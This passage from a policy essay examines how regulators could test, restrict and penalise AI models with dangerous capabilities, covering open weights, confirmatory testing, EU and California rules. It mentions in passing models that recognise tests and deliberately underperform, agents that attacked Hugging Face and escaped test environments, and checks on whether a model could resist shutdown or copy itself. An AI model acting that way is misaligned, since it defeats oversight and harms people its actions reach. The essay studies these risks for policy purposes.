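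Wiblin thinks this timetable matters because AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as next summer. He advocates the cap, and the date is a forecast. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is some reason for concern, but it doesn't show that full automation is that close.

The cap would also be hard to define. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else. Suppose a company devotes 30% of its computing power to AI agents that do research, and the state sets a cap of 20%. If the company reclassified half of that work as "software maintenance", it would report 15% and fall under the cap without changing the work itself. Exempting safety research would protect useful work, but companies could then relabel other research as safety research.

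A cap on the share of computing power used for automated research also doesn't limit the amount. A company with 100 units could use 20 under the 20% cap, and 40 after doubling its data centres. The state could set an absolute limit instead, but would have to tighten it as algorithms became more efficient. The disclosure requirement seems worth having even without a cap, because a regulator that saw a sudden rise in automated research would know to test more often.

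### Open weights

Every restriction described so far weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so the regulator's best opportunity to act is before publication.

Before a developer releases an open model, testers should examine the versions that others could make as well as the one the developer plans to publish. They could spend a fixed amount on fine-tuning the model, then run it with the best available software and a large token budget. If it came close to a threshold, the regulator could apply a safety buffer and treat it as over. A closed model with the same score could go on sale with a warning level, because its developer could still withdraw it. Developers of open models would dislike this difference in treatment, but it is justified because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published.

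Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model in January may be available for anyone to download by May. The estimate concerns general performance, so the lag for a particular listed capability could be longer or shorter. Still, restricting only the leading closed model may do little to delay access. California's legislature raised a related concern in its 2025 AI law, which says that models less advanced than the leading ones may later pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

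Whether four months' warning is enough depends on the danger. For hacking, the regulator could let security firms use the closed model to find and repair flaws before criminals had an equivalent. Four months would be enough to repair much widely used software, though probably not the old systems in many clinics and factories. For a new biological weapon, four months would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. The regulator gains more time if it tests models when their developers first use them internally. If a company used its model for three months before releasing it, the warning would come about seven months before a comparable open model appeared.

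A country could forbid its own developers to publish the weights of a listed model, but foreign developers might publish similar ones. The country's companies would then lose customers, and the public would gain little protection. This is a strong reason to seek agreement with other countries on the most severe entries. The case for dropping the restriction during negotiations is weaker, because reducing the number of developers who can publish a dangerous model may still delay its release.

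After publication, the regulator could put duties on the websites that host models. Under the UK offence covering abuse-image generators, a site that stores users' files isn't guilty if it didn't know that a file was one and removes it promptly on finding out. A similar rule for models altered to restore a banned capability would make them harder for casual users to find. Determined users could still get copies privately, so the regulator would also have to warn the organisations at risk and help them prepare.

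Some developers may choose to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Users can't simply switch off this safeguard, as they might a refusal. But a skilled user might add the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, so the laboratory should test how much effort that takes.

### Security research and competition

Rules on tools can discourage people who look for flaws in good faith. A researcher who finds a way past a model's safeguards may need to build a working demonstration to convince the developer. If the law treats that demonstration as an illegal tool, the researcher may not report the flaw, and it will remain for someone else to find.

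American copyright law has had this problem for years. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, and security researchers have one. These exemptions cover breaking a lock but not supplying the tools to do it, so a researcher may be allowed to use a tool that nobody is allowed to sell. In 2024, the government rejected a request for an exemption for research on generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the AI companies' terms of use, which an exemption wouldn't change.

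An AI law could address those terms by preventing developers from suing or banning people who test their systems in good faith and report what they find. The UK's system of authorised testers gives organisations more certainty than a defence they would have to prove in court, but it leaves out anyone ministers haven't approved. It might work better to combine the two, so that large laboratories could register in advance and independent researchers could rely on a general defence if they limited their tests, kept dangerous results private and told the developer promptly. The most dangerous biological work should probably still require permission in advance.

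Retesting may also burden smaller companies more than the largest developers. A $1 million test would add 2% to the cost of training a $50 million model but would triple the cost of a $500,000 modification. A developer that also sells fine-tuning could welcome the rule, because it would drive independent services out of the market. The regulator could pay for the tests from the levy on large developers and set a deadline for its decisions. The original developer shouldn't have the power to approve or block a rival's modification.

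If only the largest companies could sell listed capabilities, competition would be affected even if tests were cheap. A small security firm might have to buy access from one of two or three suppliers, on whatever terms they set. Published models give such firms an alternative and let outsiders study how the models work. The regulator should therefore restrict publication only for the few listed capabilities whose misuse could cause the gravest harm.

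## Deciding what follows from a test result

In the invented country, a laboratory has reported that Heron broke into 9 of 20 simulated networks, above the list's threshold of 5. The regulator could restrict Heron at once or wait for a second laboratory to confirm the result. The better choice depends on how often laboratories are wrong and which kind of mistake does more damage.

### How often a positive result is wrong

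Suppose the regulator tests 100 models, of which 5 have a listed capability. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A screening test catches 60% of the models that have the capability and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. On average, it finds 3, misses 2 and wrongly flags 1.9 of the other 95. So about 39% of the flagged models don't have the capability, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%. If just 1 model in 100 had the capability, about 77% of the flagged models would be false alarms.

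The regulator then gives the flagged models a slower and more expensive confirmatory test, which catches 90% of models that have a prohibited capability and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. On average, it confirms 2.7 of the 3 real cases and 0.04 of the 1.9 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of confirmed results are wrong. It wrongly clears the other 0.3 real cases, and it can't catch the 2 models with a prohibited capability that passed the screening test, because they don't take it. The table compares this with other ways of using the two tests.

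| Rule | Found, of 5 | Missed, of 5 | Wrongly restricted, of 95 | Confirmatory tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test only | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Confirmatory test for flagged models | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.04 | About 5 |
| Confirmatory test only, for every model | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Both tests for every model, restricting it if either is positive | 4.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 100 |

In the invented country, a second laboratory repeats one test in five, chosen at random. If the repeats used the confirmatory test, they would find an average of only about 0.36 of the 2 missed models. Random repeats are mainly useful for keeping the laboratories honest.

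The figures for combined tests assume that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong result on one test doesn't make a model more likely than similar models to get a wrong result on the other. Suppose both laboratories use a scoring program that sometimes records break-ins that never happened, and this causes half of the screening test's false alarms. The confirmatory test would repeat those mistakes and wrongly confirm about 1 in every 100 models tested, instead of 1 in 2,500. About a quarter of all confirmed results would be wrong.

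Both tests can also miss a capability for the same reason. If the 2 models that passed the screening test recognise both tests and deliberately underperform, the confirmatory test will miss their capabilities too, however well it did on models with planted capabilities.

The second laboratory should therefore use its own networks, scoring program and staff, and it may also need different AI tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to a model), according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If two laboratories used the same model to read their records, both might miss the same trick.

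### Confirmation and the developer's reply

In sport, a doping case ends if the athlete's B sample, taken from the same urine as the A sample, doesn't confirm the A sample's result. This protects athletes from laboratory errors but doesn't catch doping that the A analysis missed.

A regulator can easily provide a "B sample" of a model by giving another laboratory a copy of the weights. But it shouldn't drop the case just because the second laboratory gets a lower score. Heron broke into only 4 networks until testers disguised the break-ins as ordinary work, so a less inventive team might never reach the threshold. The second laboratory should first replay the recorded break-ins to check that they were genuine, then test Heron on new networks with a similar disguise. If the scores still differ, the regulator should look for the reason, and discard the original result if the scoring was faulty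 or the testers gave forbidden help.

The developer should have a chance to point out such faults. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fining developers of general-purpose models, gives a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, while the company sees a version without other parties' secrets. The same arrangement could work well for a capability list. If outside experts could examine the test networks for Heron's developer without describing them to the company, the regulator wouldn't have to retire the networks after every dispute.

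### How sure the regulator has to be

Restricting a harmless model costs money, and leaving a dangerous one on sale may cost far more. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *C* the cost of restricting it if it doesn't, and *H* the net harm that a restriction prevents if it does. Restricting the model is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

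Suppose a month's restriction costs $20 million if the model is harmless and prevents $200 million of harm if it's dangerous. The regulator should then restrict the model if *p* is above about 9%. In the example of 100 models, a flagged model has a 61% chance of having the capability, so the regulator should restrict it before the confirmatory test. A model that passed the screening test has a 2% chance, so it can go on sale.

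For a biological weapon, *H* might be $2 billion, which would lower the cutoff to about 1%. Passing the screening test would no longer be enough, so the regulator should also give every model the confirmatory test. If the two tests' errors were independent, a model that passed both would have about a 0.2% chance of having the capability. The dollar amounts will always be rough guesses, but writing them down lets a regulator explain why it treats two list entries differently.

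A regulator needs stronger evidence to impose a fine than to impose a temporary restriction, because waiting a few months to fine a company doesn't make the public less safe. In anti-doping cases, the sports body has to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than a balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it seems about right for fining a company.

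According to Wiblin, California's November 2026 report would make developers prove that they comply with the state's rules, and a court could stop further development until they did. It is reasonable to make a developer prove that it meets the conditions attached to a capability, since it knows who can access its model's weights. But a developer shouldn't have to prove that its model lacks a capability, because no number of failed attempts to elicit the capability can establish that.

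### Interim measures

For many substances, sports bodies must provisionally suspend an athlete after a positive A sample, before the full hearing. The European Commission can similarly order urgent interim measures against an AI developer before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a prima facie finding (one that looks sound on first examination) that the developer has broken the AI Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

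The technology trade association CCIA Europe opposed this power when the regulation was still a draft, but the final version kept it. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the AI Act allows such measures against AI systems but not against the models they are built on. It also warned that a measure against one model could disrupt many products that use it and might be unworkable for open-source models.

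The argument about scope isn't very persuasive, because the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. CCIA Europe's argument about fairness is stronger, because the article that creates this power doesn't give the developer a hearing before the measure takes effect.

Heron's regulator could avoid that problem by acting first and holding the hearing within a week. On the day it receives the laboratory's report, it would stop general sales and forbid publication of the weights, but let vetted security firms keep their access. These restrictions would end after 60 days unless the second laboratory had confirmed the result. Any time the company delayed that laboratory's access would not count toward the 60 days.

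### Strict liability for the model, fault for the company

An athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has usually committed a violation, even if someone else contaminated the athlete's food. Intent and carelessness mostly affect the length of the ban. The usual justification is that athletes can control what they swallow and that sports bodies could rarely prove intent.

Strict liability, which applies regardless of intent, is a good basis for restricting a model. If Heron can break into company networks, its customers can misuse that ability whether or not anyone meant Heron to have it. But strict liability would be a poor basis for fining the developer, because a capability may appear during training without anyone planning it, and a developer that could be fined for finding one would have a reason not to look. The developer should instead be fined for hiding the capability, refusing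 to give testers access or breaking the conditions on a sale.

The EU's rules on fines for general-purpose models come close to this. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, and breaking the AI Act's other rules.

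To get a therapeutic use exemption, athletes generally have to show that they have a diagnosed condition, that no permitted treatment is a reasonable alternative, and that the drug won't raise their performance above its normal healthy level. The exemption covers one person and one treatment for a limited time.

An AI exemption could follow this pattern, but it should go to the customer who needs the capability. A security firm might show that weaker models can't find the flaws it is paid to find, then get access to Heron's hacking abilities for named staff for a year. Heron's maker would need separate permission to hold and supply the model, and its need for revenue shouldn't justify an exemption. The regulator would also have to monitor the security firm more closely than sports authorities monitor athletes with medical exemptions, because a misused hacking tool can harm people who never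 agreed to the risk.

### A ban or conditional permission for Astra

OpenAI had to make this kind of choice for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). It began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

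If a public list had put Critical cyber capability in its banned grade, nobody could have used Astra, even to write a letter or check a proof. Defenders would also have lost a tool for finding flaws before criminals did. Conditional permission preserves those benefits, but it depends on OpenAI's filters working and on nobody stealing the weights. It also does little about harm that no customer requests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so vetting customers wouldn't have prevented the attack.

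OpenAI set the threshold, rated the model and chose the conditions itself. A regulator might have chosen the same conditions, but it couldn't have run a proper confirmatory test in the two days between the announcement and the first release. This is another reason to write the conditions in advance and to test models before developers use them internally.

An outright ban makes more sense when there are hardly any legitimate users, as with the generators of child abuse images and non-consensual sexual images that the EU has banned since 2 December 2026. Vetting customers would make little sense there, because the product itself is the harm. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

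### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The detailed procedure followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, usually starts by asking a company for information. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out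 these evaluations.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to require access to the weights, the computers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, which would help keep test networks secret.

After an evaluation, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 93* also allows talks beforehand, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

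The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents escaping from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture.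 The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Several outlets described these requests as an investigation. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

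The companies may argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Until a court settles the question, the Act is a doubtful basis for acting on a capability that has appeared only in testing.

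### California's liability rule and proposed shutdown order

California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, lets courts consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. If the auditor followed a standard identified under the law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the versions published by CalMatters, an early draft would have made certification by an approved organisation a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

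Suppose a customer uses Heron to break into a clinic, and the clinic sues Heron's maker. Under the early draft, a certificate could have defeated the claim. Under the final law, a court can weigh the audit against other evidence, such as an engineer's warning that the company ignored. The law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the law's meaning as unclear but suggests that an audit may count in the company's favour. The wording doesn't specify which side an audit helps, so the clinic could presumably use one that had found a problem the company never fixed.

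Courts would be wrong to treat a pass as conclusive. In the example of 100 models, 2 of the roughly 95 that passed the screening test had the capability. No court can have applied the rule to a verification organisation's audit yet, because the state hasn't finished the criteria for designating these organisations. Lawsuits are going ahead without such audits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks.

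The state's November report also proposes an emergency shutdown order. According to UA.News, officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control over a model, and only if the company had failed or refused to contain the danger. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterward.

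To prepare for such an order, companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent evaluators would check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Models already running on independent outside servers would still be difficult to shut down, according to the article.

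Wiblin expects companies to challenge the law on the grounds that it restricts free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or denies them due process. The court review and the duty to use the mildest effective measure should help the law withstand the due process challenge.

A shutdown order would rarely be the right response to a laboratory result. Heron scored 9, but it doesn't put anyone in imminent danger while it remains in a sealed test site, so an ordinary sales restriction is enough. A shutdown order would be more useful if a model were already attacking computers and its developer wouldn't stop it.

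The federal government has chosen voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored a bad audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

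| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information | In force | Yes, several times since August |
| EU evaluations, market restrictions and fines | In force | Not against OpenAI or Anthropic, going by the Commission's statement |
| SB 813's liability rule | Law | No, because the state hasn't designated any verification organisations |
| California's shutdown order | Proposal | No |
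| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | It contains no power to use |

### Appeals and publication

A developer may appeal because it thinks the test was faulty or the penalty too harsh. A technical panel could settle disputes about the test within weeks, and a court could rule on legal questions and the fine. The restriction should normally stay in force during the appeal, since developers would otherwise have a reason to appeal every time. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, and the risk of a larger fine may discourage companies from appealing just to gain time.

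The regulator should usually wait for confirmation before it publishes a positive result, because about two in five flagged models in the example don't have the capability. If it has already frozen sales, customers will notice, so it can say that a second test is under way. Once the result is confirmed, it should publish the score, the conditions and its reasons, but not the method of attack. It should also publish passes, and state the limits of the test so that nobody mistakes a pass for proof of safety.

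### Fixed consequences or discretion?

With fixed consequences, the list would determine what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Developers could plan for the result, and a large company couldn't bargain for better terms than a small one. Fixed rules also make it harder for politicians to interfere, because a commissioner who can choose whether to act is easier to pressure than one whom the law requires to act. Bloomberg reports that EU proceedings could increase tension with the United States, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

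However, fixed rules can treat similar models very differently. A model that breaks into 5 networks is barely more dangerous than one that breaks into 4, yet only the first is restricted to vetted customers. A rule may also suddenly restrict a model that hospitals depend on, as CCIA Europe's warning about downstream products suggests. And a severe automatic penalty for having a capability would give developers more reason to hide it.

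The stronger case is for fixing the restriction in advance and giving the regulator some discretion over the penalty. Once a second laboratory confirmed the result, the company could supply Heron only to vetted security firms and would not be fined for having submitted it honestly. The regulator could give a hospital extra time to switch to another model, but it would have to publish its reasons and set an end date. If the company had hidden Heron's ability, it would face a minimum fine, which the regulator could raise according to the company's intent, its revenue and how long the deception lasted.
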